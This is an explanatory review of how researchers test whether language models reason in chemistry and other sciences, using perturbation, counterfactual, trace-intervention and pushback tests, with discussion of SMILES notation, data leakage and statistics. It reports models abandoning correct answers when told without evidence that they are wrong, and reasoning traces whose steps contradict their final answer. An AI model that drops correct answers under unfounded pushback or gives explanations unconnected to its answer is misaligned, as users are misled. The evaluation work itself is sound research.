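# Testing whether language models reason in a scientific domain: perturbation and counterfactual prompts in chemistry and other sciences

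## Fine-tuned models in science and the question of whether they reason

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers can train one further on a single scientific task, such as naming the product of a chemical reaction, and it may then answer most test questions correctly. Correct answers alone don't show whether it reasons about the chemistry, so researchers change the problem in a controlled way and check whether the answer changes as it should.

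*SciReasoner* (2025) describes a model trained on tasks from several sciences. One of its example questions lists ethyl iodide, 2-bromobenzoic acid, a solvent, water and sodium bicarbonate, and asks for a likely product. The answer is an ester, ethyl 2-bromobenzoate. A chemist would say that the bicarbonate takes a proton from the acid, leaving a negatively charged oxygen that attacks the carbon bonded to the iodine, and the iodine leaves. But the prompt gives the molecules as text. Ethyl iodide is CCI, the acid is O=C(O)C1=CC=CC=C1Br, and the product is CCOC(=O)C1=CC=CC=C1Br. A model that has processed thousands of similar pairs could drop the I and attach the CC to the acid's oxygen, without any step involving protons or charges. A scoring program compares only the final string, so it would mark both methods correct.

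### Molecules written as text

The notation in this example is SMILES, which writes a molecule as one line of characters. Letters stand for atoms, most hydrogens are left out, an equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has two carbons and an oxygen in a row, so a chemist can correctly write either CCO, starting at the carbon end, or OCC, starting at the oxygen. To compare answers, researchers use a program to convert every string to one standard form for each molecule, called the canonical SMILES.

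Chemists predict how a molecule will react largely from its functional groups, small arrangements of atoms that react in characteristic ways, such as the carboxylic acid group in 2-bromobenzoic acid. Forward reaction prediction means naming the main product of a reaction from its starting materials. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) call this task a natural probe of chemical reasoning because a model has to recognise which groups react, infer the likeliest transformation and choose between competing products. They count a prediction as correct only when its canonical SMILES exactly matches that of the recorded product.

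This case for the task assumes that no simpler method works, but there is some evidence that simpler methods at least help. *Augmenting Molecular Language Models with Local n-gram Memory* (2026) reports that giving small chemistry models an explicit memory for short runs of SMILES characters raised their accuracy on a standard set of patent reactions by 0.9 to 1.5% in relative terms, and that a model with 15 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and the added memory beat a rival with 44 million. The gain is small, and its meaning is unclear because a short run such as C(=O)O often represents a functional group, so a memory for character patterns is partly a memory for chemistry.

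### From general model to specialist

Developers first pre-train a language model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples and adjusting its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a particular dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, gives the example of a general model trained further on radiological images. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the desired output.

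In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, coding or the matching of canonical SMILES, developers can assign rewards without a human judge. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In self-training, a model attempts each training question several times, and developers train it on the correct attempts. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can also be used as training material.

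Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chem-R*, used most of these methods on one chemistry model. They first fine-tuned it on question–answer pairs, including reactants matched with their products, which they say require only "static mapping". Then a teacher model, given the functional groups and the final answer, wrote reasoning traces for the student to imitate. The researchers removed the answer from each trace, had it regenerated from the remaining text, and kept only the traces that yielded the correct answer. Finally, they trained the model by reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy. The filter ensures that a trace leads to its answer, but it does not check the chemistry in each sentence. Wang and colleagues warn that supervision by outcome alone can produce flawed reasoning chains.

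### Reasoning and pattern matching as behaviour

For the purpose of testing, a model reasons about a problem if its answers depend on, and follow from, the facts that determine the correct answer. It matches patterns if its answers depend on how closely the problem resembles its training data. These definitions don't require a view about what, if anything, goes on in a model's mind.

Editing a question can help distinguish a model that reasons from one that relies on memory. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes how each should respond to edited mathematics problems. If a small edit changes the meaning, the memorising model should tend to repeat the old answer, while the reasoning model should adapt. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning, the memorising model may fail, but the reasoning model's performance should remain stable.

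*Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction* (Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee, 2021) found both kinds of behaviour in a single model, the Molecular Transformer, which treats reaction prediction as translation from the reactants' SMILES to the product's. One case was the Friedel–Crafts acylation, which attaches a carbon–oxygen group to a benzene ring. The group already on the ring determines where the new one goes. When that group is fluorine, the new group attaches mostly at the "para" position, directly opposite, and the model predicted this correctly. But the fluorine contributed almost nothing to the prediction, according to a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the choice between two products. The researchers therefore replaced the fluorine with groups that direct the new group to the "meta" position, two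 places round the ring, and the model still predicted para.

The same model did better on epoxidation, which adds an oxygen across a carbon–carbon double bond. In a molecule with two such bonds, the one with more carbon groups attached reacts faster. The model picked the right bond, and the estimate gave significant weight to the two methyl groups that make it react faster. Kovács and colleagues count this as a correct prediction for the right reason. The model was also right on two other examples from the literature, one with a reagent that appears only 14 times in the training data. In the original case, however, it gave the correct product a probability of 0.43, only 0.025 more than the wrong one.

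Reasoning and pattern matching are better understood as the ends of a range. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) places verbatim recitation at one end and fresh reasoning at the other, with much of what language models do in between. For example, a model has memorised that Paris is the capital of France, but it can use the fact in sentences it has never processed. When the researchers removed the components of a language model's weights that they had linked to recitation, the model got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but its general logical reasoning survived. They also point out that models' successes on novel tasks near the limits of human ability count strongly against memorisation as a complete explanation. Whether a model reasons therefore has to be asked about a given kind of problem.

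### Why held-out accuracy does not settle it

Developers usually test a fine-tuned model by training it on part of a dataset and reporting its accuracy on the rest. If the two parts were cleanly separated, a high score shows that the model has done more than recite the exact items it trained on. But two models that give the same answers to the test questions get the same score, even if they would behave differently on other questions.

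In chemistry, test questions tend to closely resemble training questions. Kovács and colleagues randomly split a large collection of US patent reactions in half and measured how similar the products were on a standard index from 0 (no structural features in common) to 1. For 78% of the test reactions, the training half contained a product with a similarity of at least 0.5, and many of these pairs also had near-identical reagents and mechanisms. The researchers then built test sets that limited how similar the test products could be to the training products. The Molecular Transformer's accuracy fell from 90.4% on a random split to 80.9% with a limit of 0.6 and 74.6% with a limit of 0.4. Every reaction type in the new test sets still occurred in training, so unfamiliar reaction types cannot explain the fall. A model that represents molecules as graphs rather than text lost about as much accuracy.

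Test reactions resemble training reactions because chemists work in teams and file patents that apply one reaction to many similar molecules, and a random split scatters these related reactions across both sets. Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, measured the effect on another patent collection. Their model scored 65% on a random split, 58% when all reactions from the same document were kept on one side of the split, and 55% when all reactions by the same author were. The random split remains a common benchmark, although *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation* (2026) observes that it measures only how well a model handles reactions like those it trained on.

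A harder split between training and test data would not settle the question by itself. Bradshaw and colleagues also withheld whole classes of reaction from training. When they removed every example of one subtype of the Suzuki coupling, a widely used way to join two carbon atoms, accuracy on that subtype dropped by less than ten percentage points, apparently because other Suzuki couplings remained in the training data. The accuracy figure is consistent both with sound chemical generalisation and with reliance on similarity to those other couplings.

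A low score can also understate what a model has learned. Grignard reagents often add twice to an ester. A model trained without that class of reaction predicted only 4.5% of the double additions correctly, compared with 91.1% for a model trained on 1,000 reactions of the class. When the researchers fed the first model's product back in as a new starting material, its accuracy rose to 49.7%. The model had evidently learned much of the necessary chemistry already, but not that the dataset records both additions as a single step.

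Leakage, where test material gets into the training data, is a cruder but persistent problem. *ConRetroBert* (2026) describes a model that works back from a product to its starting materials. The plan was to train it on about 699,000 patent reactions and test it on USPTO-50k, a benchmark of some 50,000 reactions from the same source. The paper reports that 2,866 reactions in the training set matched reactions in the benchmark's test set, which has 4,890. Comparing strings alone would not have found them all, because the same reaction can appear with its reactants in a different order or its molecules written differently, as ethanol can be written CCO or OCC.

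Annotations can also leak the answer. Reaction datasets often number the atoms to match each atom in the product to its origin in the reactants, which requires knowing both sides of the reaction. *Learning Graph Models for Retrosynthesis Prediction* (2020) reports that in USPTO-50k, the product atom numbered 1 was part of the reacting site about 75% of the time. A model could therefore score well by using atom 1 to locate the reacting site. *Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus* (2023) reports that some published results on the benchmark were flawed for this reason.

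*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) deleted the question from math word problems, and some models still had high accuracy. Their correct answers used the same working as for the intact problems, which suggests that the training data contained very similar problems.

Even a clean dataset can contain incidental patterns that a model can learn. Public data on drug activity, for instance, come from laboratories with recognisable styles. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (2025) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements. The researchers estimated from a molecule's structure which of 1,815 prolific authors had probably made it, then predicted drug activity from only those estimates and the identity of the target protein. They scored about 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score is modest, and the protein's identity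 presumably accounts for some of it, but the predictor had no direct information about the molecule's features. *Clever Materials* (2026) looks for the same problem in five materials-science tasks, including predicting battery capacity and solar-cell efficiency, and criticises researchers for seldom testing such rival explanations.

### What narrow training adds to the problem

A model fine-tuned only on one collection of patents can lower its training error by learning any regularity in the data, whether or not it has anything to do with chemistry. A shortcut specific to those patents is of little use to a model that must also translate, write code and answer history questions.

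Kovács and colleagues showed how strongly skewed training data can bias a model. In the patent data, para products so outnumber meta products in Friedel–Crafts acylations that a model could score 98% on the training examples by always predicting para. To isolate the effect, they generated artificial reactions, trained the Molecular Transformer architecture on different mixtures of para and meta cases, and tested it on equal numbers of each. After balanced training, the model predicted the two in equal amounts. With 10% meta reactions in training, the bias shrank as training went on but never disappeared. With about 1%, the mixture closest to the real data, the model never learned to predict a meta product. The Molecular Transformer learns only from reaction data, whereas a fine-tuned language model brings some chemistry from pre-training. That may weaken the effect, but training still rewards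 the model for favoring the more common product.

Narrowly trained models are usually tested narrowly, too. When the test questions come from the same dataset as the training examples, a model gets credit for learning the dataset's conventions. USPTO-50k, for example, often omits the reagent that drives a reaction. Aneesh and colleagues found the necessary agent missing from most of the prompts for reductions, oxidations and deprotections (the removal of a temporary protecting group). Kimi K3, a large general model not trained on the dataset, typically concluded from such prompts that no reaction would occur. The researchers treat that as a real error, but they accept that a model trained on the dataset partly learns how it records reactions. Chemistry benchmarks in general do not make up for this weakness. *Beyond Chemical QA* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that they concentrate on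 simple knowledge retrieval and neglect step-by-step reasoning.

The reasoning trace may not supply the missing evidence, because it can contain an error and still end with the correct answer. Aneesh and colleagues print one of the 40,000 traces that Kimi K3 wrote to train their smaller models. The prompt for it included the recorded product. The reaction joins a carboxylic acid to 5-aminoisoquinoline, which has one nitrogen in its ring system and another in an amino group outside it. The trace contains the correct name for the reaction, amide formation, and a plausible mechanism, but it then has the ring nitrogen attacking the acid. The final product shows that the amino group attacks instead. The error stayed in the training data alongside the correct answer. A smaller model trained on such examples learns to write an explanation and finish with the right product, but its accuracy alone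 cannot show whether the product depends on the explanation.

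## How perturbation and counterfactual tests are designed and scored

Most tests of what a model's answer depends on use one of five designs, which differ in what the researcher changes.

| Design | Example of a change | Expected of a model that reasons | Expected of a model that matches patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving change | Write ethanol as OCC instead of CCO, or add an irrelevant fact | Gives the same answer | May lose the answer if the new form is less familiar |
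| Answer-changing edit | Swap a group that directs a reaction to the para position for one that directs it to meta | Gives the new correct answer | Tends to repeat the old answer |
| Counterfactual premise | Ask for a sum in base 9 | Gives the answer that follows from the premise | Tends to give the answer that is right under the usual assumptions |
| Trace intervention | Replace a step in the model's written reasoning with a false one | Follows the false step to a different answer, or corrects it | Gives the same answer whatever the step contains |
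| Pushback | Tell the model that its answer is wrong, without evidence | Rechecks, and keeps a correct answer | Changes the answer because the message asks for a change |

Answer-preserving and answer-changing edits work best together, because a model can pass either test for a bad reason. A model that ignores half of the question, for example, will pass many tests in which that half changes and the answer doesn't. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built both kinds of test from the same logic problems, each of which gives some premises and asks a yes-or-no question. In one version they put one, two or four irrelevant sentences before the premises, which doesn't change the right answer. In the other they negated a premise, making men immortal, for example, which flips the right answer. The irrelevant sentences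 mainly affected systems in which the language model translates the problem into formal logic for a separate program to solve, while the negated premises affected every method. A negated premise usually also contradicts common knowledge, so a model that fails may have overlooked the edit or let common knowledge override it.

Trace interventions and pushback are harder to interpret. If the answer stays the same after the trace is damaged, the model could have ignored the trace or repaired the damage. For pushback, Aneesh and colleagues argue that an ideal model would ignore the message, since it carries no information about the reaction. This standard is a little strict, because a careful person told "you're wrong" might reasonably recheck the answer. But rechecking should correct some wrong answers and make few right ones wrong, so researchers need to count these two kinds of change separately.

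### Two early tests

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) made counterfactual tests of this kind well known. It changed a rule in each of 11 tasks that language models did well. For example, addition moved from base 10 to bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, a programming language numbered its lists from 1 instead of 0, and the knights and bishops in chess swapped starting squares. A model should add about as well in base 9 as in base 10 if it has a general procedure for addition, and worse in base 9 if its procedure is tailored to base 10.

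The four models Wu and colleagues tested, including GPT-4, usually beat chance on the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the familiar ones. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from near-perfect to near zero. Models that did better on the familiar version of a task usually did better on the altered version too, which suggests that some of the skill carries over. Wu and colleagues didn't conclude that the models were merely reciting.

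*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser kind of answer-preserving change, which keeps the method of solution but may alter the final number. The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Most models scored lower than on the originals, but often only slightly. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, and GPT-4o from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

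Adding irrelevant facts lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Two of the models subtracted the five and answered 185. On problems with irrelevant facts added, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini fell from 85% to 18%. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted the results as support for the view that models match patterns instead of reasoning formally.

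Later models do better on at least some versions of these tests. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on newly written irrelevant facts. After the researchers removed the ambiguous facts, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which they could not distinguish from no change. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports less favourable results on variants of GSM8K problems that differ from the originals in meaning, at six levels of filtering, from none to the strictest. Without a filter, GPT-4.1 lost 2.8% and Grok 3 lost 1.1%, though the Grok 3 drop is within the range of chance. With the strictest filter, they lost 12.2% and 14.0%. Filtering the altered problems removed any measurable drop in one study and increased it severalfold in the other, so a drop is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the items.

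### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the altered ones. This is a net figure, because some answers go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. Two flip rates separate these flows. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the original items, *c* the share of its correct answers that become wrong after the change, and *r* the share of its wrong answers that become correct. The model keeps a fraction *a*(1 − *c*) of all the items and gains a fraction (1 − *a*)*r*. Therefore:

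new accuracy = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

The accuracy drop is *ac* − (1 − *a*)*r*. The same formula holds for an answer-changing edit, but "correct" then means correct for the edited problem, so a model that repeats its originally correct answer is scored as wrong.

In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, so *a* = 0.6 for both. A researcher then rewords the questions.

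| | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers rescued | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 600 (*c* = 0.05) | 0 of 400 (*r* = 0) | 57% | 3 points |
| Model B | 150 of 600 (*c* = 0.25) | 120 of 400 (*r* = 0.30) | 57% | 3 points |

The accuracy drop is the same for both models, but the rewording changed the outcome on 30 questions for model A and 270 for model B. Model A is fairly stable, while model B's success on a given question depends heavily on the wording or on luck. The accuracy drop doesn't show this difference.

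The expected flip rates depend on the design. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue in an appendix that when only the names in a problem change, a true reasoner should solve and fail the same problems as before. In the notation above, *c* and *r* should both be zero. Their example model, Gemma2-9b, did not meet this standard, which leaves no room for slips. They accept that people slip too, but think this is very rare on problems this simple.

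After pushback, by contrast, a high *r* is a good sign, because a model that rechecks its work should find some of its mistakes. Aneesh and colleagues told their smaller reaction-prediction model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model gave up 22–32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage of training, and rescued only about 6% of its wrong ones. The formula also shows why the accuracy drop can understate the loss of correct answers in a weak model. If only 30% of the first answers are right, a rescue rate of 6% offsets the loss of 14% of the correct ones.

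Consistency is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer to every variant, right or wrong. Unlike either flip rate, it reflects changes from one wrong answer to another. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures a version that needs no answer key. The model answers a question, answers it again with one fact changed, and then answers a third time with the change undone. Its first and third answers should agree. On GSM8K, most of the models tested were correct more often than they were consistent, while the reverse was generally true on a test about the behaviour of short computer programs.

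A model can score perfectly on consistency by being wrong in the same way each time, so the measure can only supplement accuracy. In the standard version of this test, the model writes all three answers in one continuous text and could copy the first into the third. Lin and colleagues warn of this copying when developers reward consistency in training, and they suggest separate runs in which each step receives only the previous answer.

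### Controls

A flip rate means little unless one knows how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. Language models usually choose each next piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The basic control is therefore a resample, a rerun of the unaltered prompt. When Aneesh and colleagues added an instruction to think longer, for instance, they compared the results with fresh answers to the prompt without it, using eight runs per reaction. Resampling is of little use when the model always takes the most likely next piece of text, as nearly all the models in *GSM-Symbolic* did, because a rerun then normally repeats the first answer. A better comparison in that case is another change to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer.

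Pushback tests need a control because any second message gives the model another chance to change its answer. Aneesh and colleagues used a neutral request to review the answer and either restate or revise it. After this request, the model changed 3–6% of its correct answers. It changed far more after the message "Your answer above is incorrect", so most of those changes must be due to the claim that the answer is wrong rather than to the extra turn.

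In trace interventions, any edit to the text might disturb the model, whatever the edit means. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, replaced correct functional groups in a model's reasoning trace with wrong ones. As a control, they replaced group names with synonyms. In Chem-R, the chemistry model trained by Wang and colleagues, the wrong groups flipped 7% of correct answers and the synonyms flipped 2.3%, so some of the 7% is probably due to the editing itself. They also made the same kind of substitution in the question, where it flipped far more answers. This comparison counters the objection that the substitutions were too mild to affect anything.

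Li and colleagues counted flips only among answers that were initially correct. This makes sense for testing whether damage to the trace spoils an answer, because an answer that was already wrong can't show that. But it leaves *r* unmeasured, and it introduces a bias when answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time. If the researcher keeps the question because the first answer was right, the next attempt will still fail half the time, even if nothing has changed. Selecting correct answers therefore guarantees some apparent losses, which researchers can measure by resampling the same items.

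A difference in accuracy may also be due to chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Because the model answers both versions of each item, the test should be paired. Li and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores items whose outcome stayed the same and checks whether the split between losses and rescues is more uneven than coin tosses would be likely to produce. In the invented example, model A has 30 losses and no rescues, which chance would almost never produce. Model B has 150 losses and 120 rescues, and chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about 8% of the time. The drop is therefore significant for the stable model but not for the erratic one. A significance test on the accuracy drop shows whether the change did harm on balance, but it doesn't measure how sensitive the model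 is to the change.

Counting eight answers about one reaction as eight reactions, or 50 versions of one template as 50 problems, also overstates the amount of independent evidence. Aneesh and colleagues therefore grouped their results by reaction.

Finally, researchers have to check that the altered items are still valid. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to verify that each template reproduced the original answer when filled with the original values. They also read ten examples from each template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. That last check helps find mistakes, but it could also lead researchers to discard questions that are merely hard.

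### Are the altered items harder?

The most general objection to these tests is that altering an item may make it harder in ways unrelated to reasoning. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, raise this objection to *GSM-Symbolic*. In the problem *GSM-Symbolic* uses to illustrate its method, a child has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. Models make more arithmetic errors with larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues used separate addition tests to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across all the new problems. For Llama3-8b-instruct, however, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points.

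Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this point. They extracted the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were right on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. But a solution contains several calculations, so even a small difference adds up. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new problems tend to contain larger numbers. They reran 20 of the models and found that the accuracy of eight changed significantly between the original and new problems. For four of these, the change was no longer significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers. So difficulty explains part of the drop, but apparently not all of it.

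Wu and colleagues face a similar objection, that arithmetic in other bases may be harder than in base 10, and they concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average than in base 10. But their results count against difficulty as the main explanation, because the models did better in base 8 than in base 9, even though sums in base 8 are longer. Familiarity explains this better, since base 8 is more common in computing and presumably in training data.

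The best reply is to change only what cannot make a problem harder, or to measure the difficulty separately. Długosz and colleagues measured it with four new prompt formats. In two of them, the model wrote a short program and the computer did the arithmetic. For phi-2, the effect vanished with both program formats but not when the model wrote out its solution in words, which suggests weak arithmetic. For gemma-2b, it vanished when the format made the model list the given quantities first, so the model perhaps had trouble keeping track of them. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. They acknowledge that a model might be more familiar with some formats than others, which would make these diagnoses less certain.

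### Ill-posed items

An altered question may also have no single right answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* argues this about the irrelevant-fact problems. Apple, where Mirzadeh and most of the original team worked, did not release them, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 usable replacements. On the full set, accuracy dropped by almost the same amount as in the original paper. The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to select the problems whose added facts were truly irrelevant, which left only 117. One of the rejected additions was a remark that some of a player's three-point baskets had later been reclassified as two-pointers, which a sensible reader would take into account. On the remaining 117 problems, the drop almost disappeared.

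This is strong evidence that ambiguity matters, but the filter may also have selected items that models find easy, because a model that labels a fact as irrelevant has already done the hard part of the problem. Claude Opus also judged the items, and the two models often disagreed, with one keeping 12% and the other 36%. The drop was indistinguishable from zero on either selection, which makes the result less dependent on one model's judgments. The kiwi problem is also hard to excuse as ambiguous, even if a solver may reasonably assume that a fact is there for a purpose, as the researchers suggest. The question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and that total includes the small ones.

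### Small samples

The original scores in *GSM-Symbolic* are based on 100 questions per model. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 independent questions will typically vary by about four points either way by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 versions of the test were more than 12 points apart, but Ivanova and colleagues reply that a gap of this size is to be expected.

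They also tested whether each model's change in score was significant, allowing for chance in both scores. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems and one did significantly better. Two of these four results may be unreliable, because the table of scores in *GSM-Symbolic* appears to contain a copying error. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same score on the new problems, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share a score. The apparent error affects the Gemma model with the largest drop and the Llama model that seemed to improve.

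Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the score on the original 100 questions as exact, and by that test nearly all the drops were significant. They now grant that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions because they think chance should play no part in whether a true reasoner solves a given problem. That objection concerns how a perfect reasoner would behave. It doesn't settle whether 100 questions are enough to detect a drop in an imperfect one, and on that question the critics are right. Długosz and colleagues had the result for every question and could compare each problem with its own variants, which may be why they found more significant changes, in eight of 20 models. Ivanova and colleagues found the large drop from irrelevant facts significant for every model, so the doubt about that result concerns the validity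 of the items, not the sample size.

### Failures of parsing and reading

Scoring programs sometimes miss correct answers. Many look for a set phrase and, if they don't find it, take the last number in the response, which may not be the answer. Długosz and colleagues found that one model, Meta-Llama-3-8B, often returned nothing when they changed the format of the worked examples in its prompt. A scoring program would count those blanks as failures of reasoning. Aneesh and colleagues report that in reaction prediction, the rule for finding the answer in the output can also shift a model's accuracy by several points. Evaluators should score every condition by the same rule, report blank and unreadable answers separately, and check whether the result holds under a different rule.

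A model may also fail because it misreads the altered question. To check for this, Wu and colleagues paired each altered task with a much simpler one that uses the same rule. For base-9 addition, they asked for the number that comes after a given one. If a model reliably answers that 18 comes after 17 and 20 comes after 18, it has evidently understood the rule, and its addition errors need another explanation. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the altered tasks. Weaker models sometimes failed the checks, so the cause of their errors is unclear. In chemistry, a researcher could similarly ask which functional groups an unfamiliar SMILES string contains before asking how the molecule reacts.

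## Writing the same molecule or question in a different way

Nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, has a ring of five carbons and one nitrogen, with an amide group attached. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) shows four correct ways to write it in SMILES.

| Form | String | Difference from the standard string |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | NC(=O)c1cccnc1 | None |
| Randomised | c1(cccnc1)C(N)=O | Starts from a different atom |
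| Kekulized | NC(=O)C1=CC=CN=C1 | Spells out single and double bonds in the ring |
| Renumbered | NC(=O)c8cccnc8 | Closes the ring with 8s instead of 1s |

Lowercase letters stand for atoms in an aromatic ring, whose bonding electrons spread around the whole ring. The Kekulized form instead uses capitals and alternating single and double bonds, so the reader has to work out that the ring is aromatic. The digits that close a ring are arbitrary labels, so any matching pair works.

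All four strings describe the same molecule, so a model that works from the structure should answer questions about it equally well whichever string it is given. There is some reason to suspect that models depend on the standard, or canonical, string. Bartmann and colleagues cite one report that training on canonical strings improved LlaSMol, a chemistry model, and another that models did significantly worse on several tasks when the strings were random.

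### Counting features and locating atoms

MolecularIQ contains 5,111 questions about 849 molecules. Some ask for a count, such as the number of carbon atoms. Others ask for the positions of atoms with a certain feature, such as belonging to a saturated ring. The rest ask for a new molecule that meets a condition, such as having exactly five saturated rings. RDKit, a widely used chemistry program, computes or checks every answer, so the scores don't depend on a human or model judge. The molecules come from a public database and may well appear in the models' training data, but the questions are new combinations, so the models are less likely to have memorised the answers.

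The questions about positions are included because a model can answer counting questions with shortcuts. For example, it can find the number of rings in nicotinamide by counting pairs of matching digits, without knowing which atoms form the ring.

Bartmann and colleagues tested 38 open-weight models, 27 general and 11 tuned for chemistry. They asked each model each question three times. For each molecule, they chose at random whether to scramble the starting point and whether to Kekulize. The table gives accuracy on the counting questions for five of the stronger general models and the three best chemistry models.

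| Model | Type | Canonical | Randomised | Kekulized | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (high effort) | General | 49.5% | 47.2% | 42.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (high effort) | General | 41.8% | 41.3% | 32.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-3 235B | General | 38.0% | 39.2% | 36.5% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | General | 37.6% | 38.5% | 33.6% | 28.7% |
| SEED-OSS | General | 27.2% | 29.9% | 20.7% | 21.1% |
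| ChemDFM-R-14B | Chemistry | 12.8% | 14.0% | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| TxGemma-27B | Chemistry | 7.2% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 6.2% |
| Ether0 | Chemistry | 3.1% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

Bartmann and colleagues write that every kind of rewriting consistently lowered the performance of the ten best models, all of them general, but their own figures are more mixed. Randomising the string changed counting accuracy by between −9% and +10% in relative terms, and four of the ten models improved. None of these changes is larger than two standard errors, so they could all be chance. The best general models seem to cope with a new starting atom, which is the purest rewriting of the three in the table because it hides nothing and adds no step.

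Kekulizing lowered accuracy more. The ten models lost 2–31% of their accuracy on the counting questions, and 5–40% when Kekulizing was combined with randomising. On the questions about positions, they lost 23–54% of their accuracy with Kekulizing alone. DeepSeek-R1, for example, fell from 34.6% to 18.9%.

Part of this loss may come from differences between the molecules rather than from notation. The researchers chose the form of each molecule at random, so the columns compare different molecules. The Kekulized results also have wider margins of error, which suggests that they rest on fewer questions, presumably because a molecule with no aromatic ring has no separate Kekulized form. If so, the canonical column includes ring-free molecules that the Kekulized column lacks, and these are probably easier. The best model answered 46.8% of all counting questions correctly, but only 43.7% of those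 about molecules with rings. A difference of that size could explain some of the smaller drops in the table, though hardly the halving of a score.

A more interesting explanation is that Kekulized strings require more chemical reasoning. Lowercase letters mark aromatic atoms in the canonical string, but in the Kekulized string the model has to infer aromaticity from the pattern of bonds. Bartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this adds a reasoning step. When they examined failed attempts, they found models relying on lowercase letters to identify aromatic rings, a rule that fails on Kekulized strings because their aromatic atoms are written in capitals. A model that loses accuracy on these strings may be reading them correctly but not know how to recognise an aromatic ring without the lowercase label.

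Randomising the string can change the correct answer to questions about positions, because the prompt numbers the atoms from left to right, starting at 0. Nicotinamide's two nitrogens, for example, are atoms 0 and 7 in the canonical string but atoms 4 and 7 in the randomised one. Randomising is therefore guaranteed to preserve the answer only for the counting questions. Even so, randomising alone had no clear effect on the ten best models on the position questions either.

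### Renumbered rings

For 15 models or settings, Bartmann and colleagues also replaced the ring-closing digits with random numbers from 1 to 100. A ring number above 9 needs a percent sign before it, which is legal in SMILES but uncommon. The questions before and after the change are all about molecules with rings, so this comparison avoids the mismatch described above.

Most of the stronger models lost little accuracy. On counting, Qwen-3 235B went from 33.6% to 33.0%, and GPT-OSS 120B at high effort went from 43.7% to 40.0%. The clear exception is GPT-OSS 20B at high effort, which fell from 36.1% to 19.5%. On the questions about positions, it lost more than half of its correct answers.

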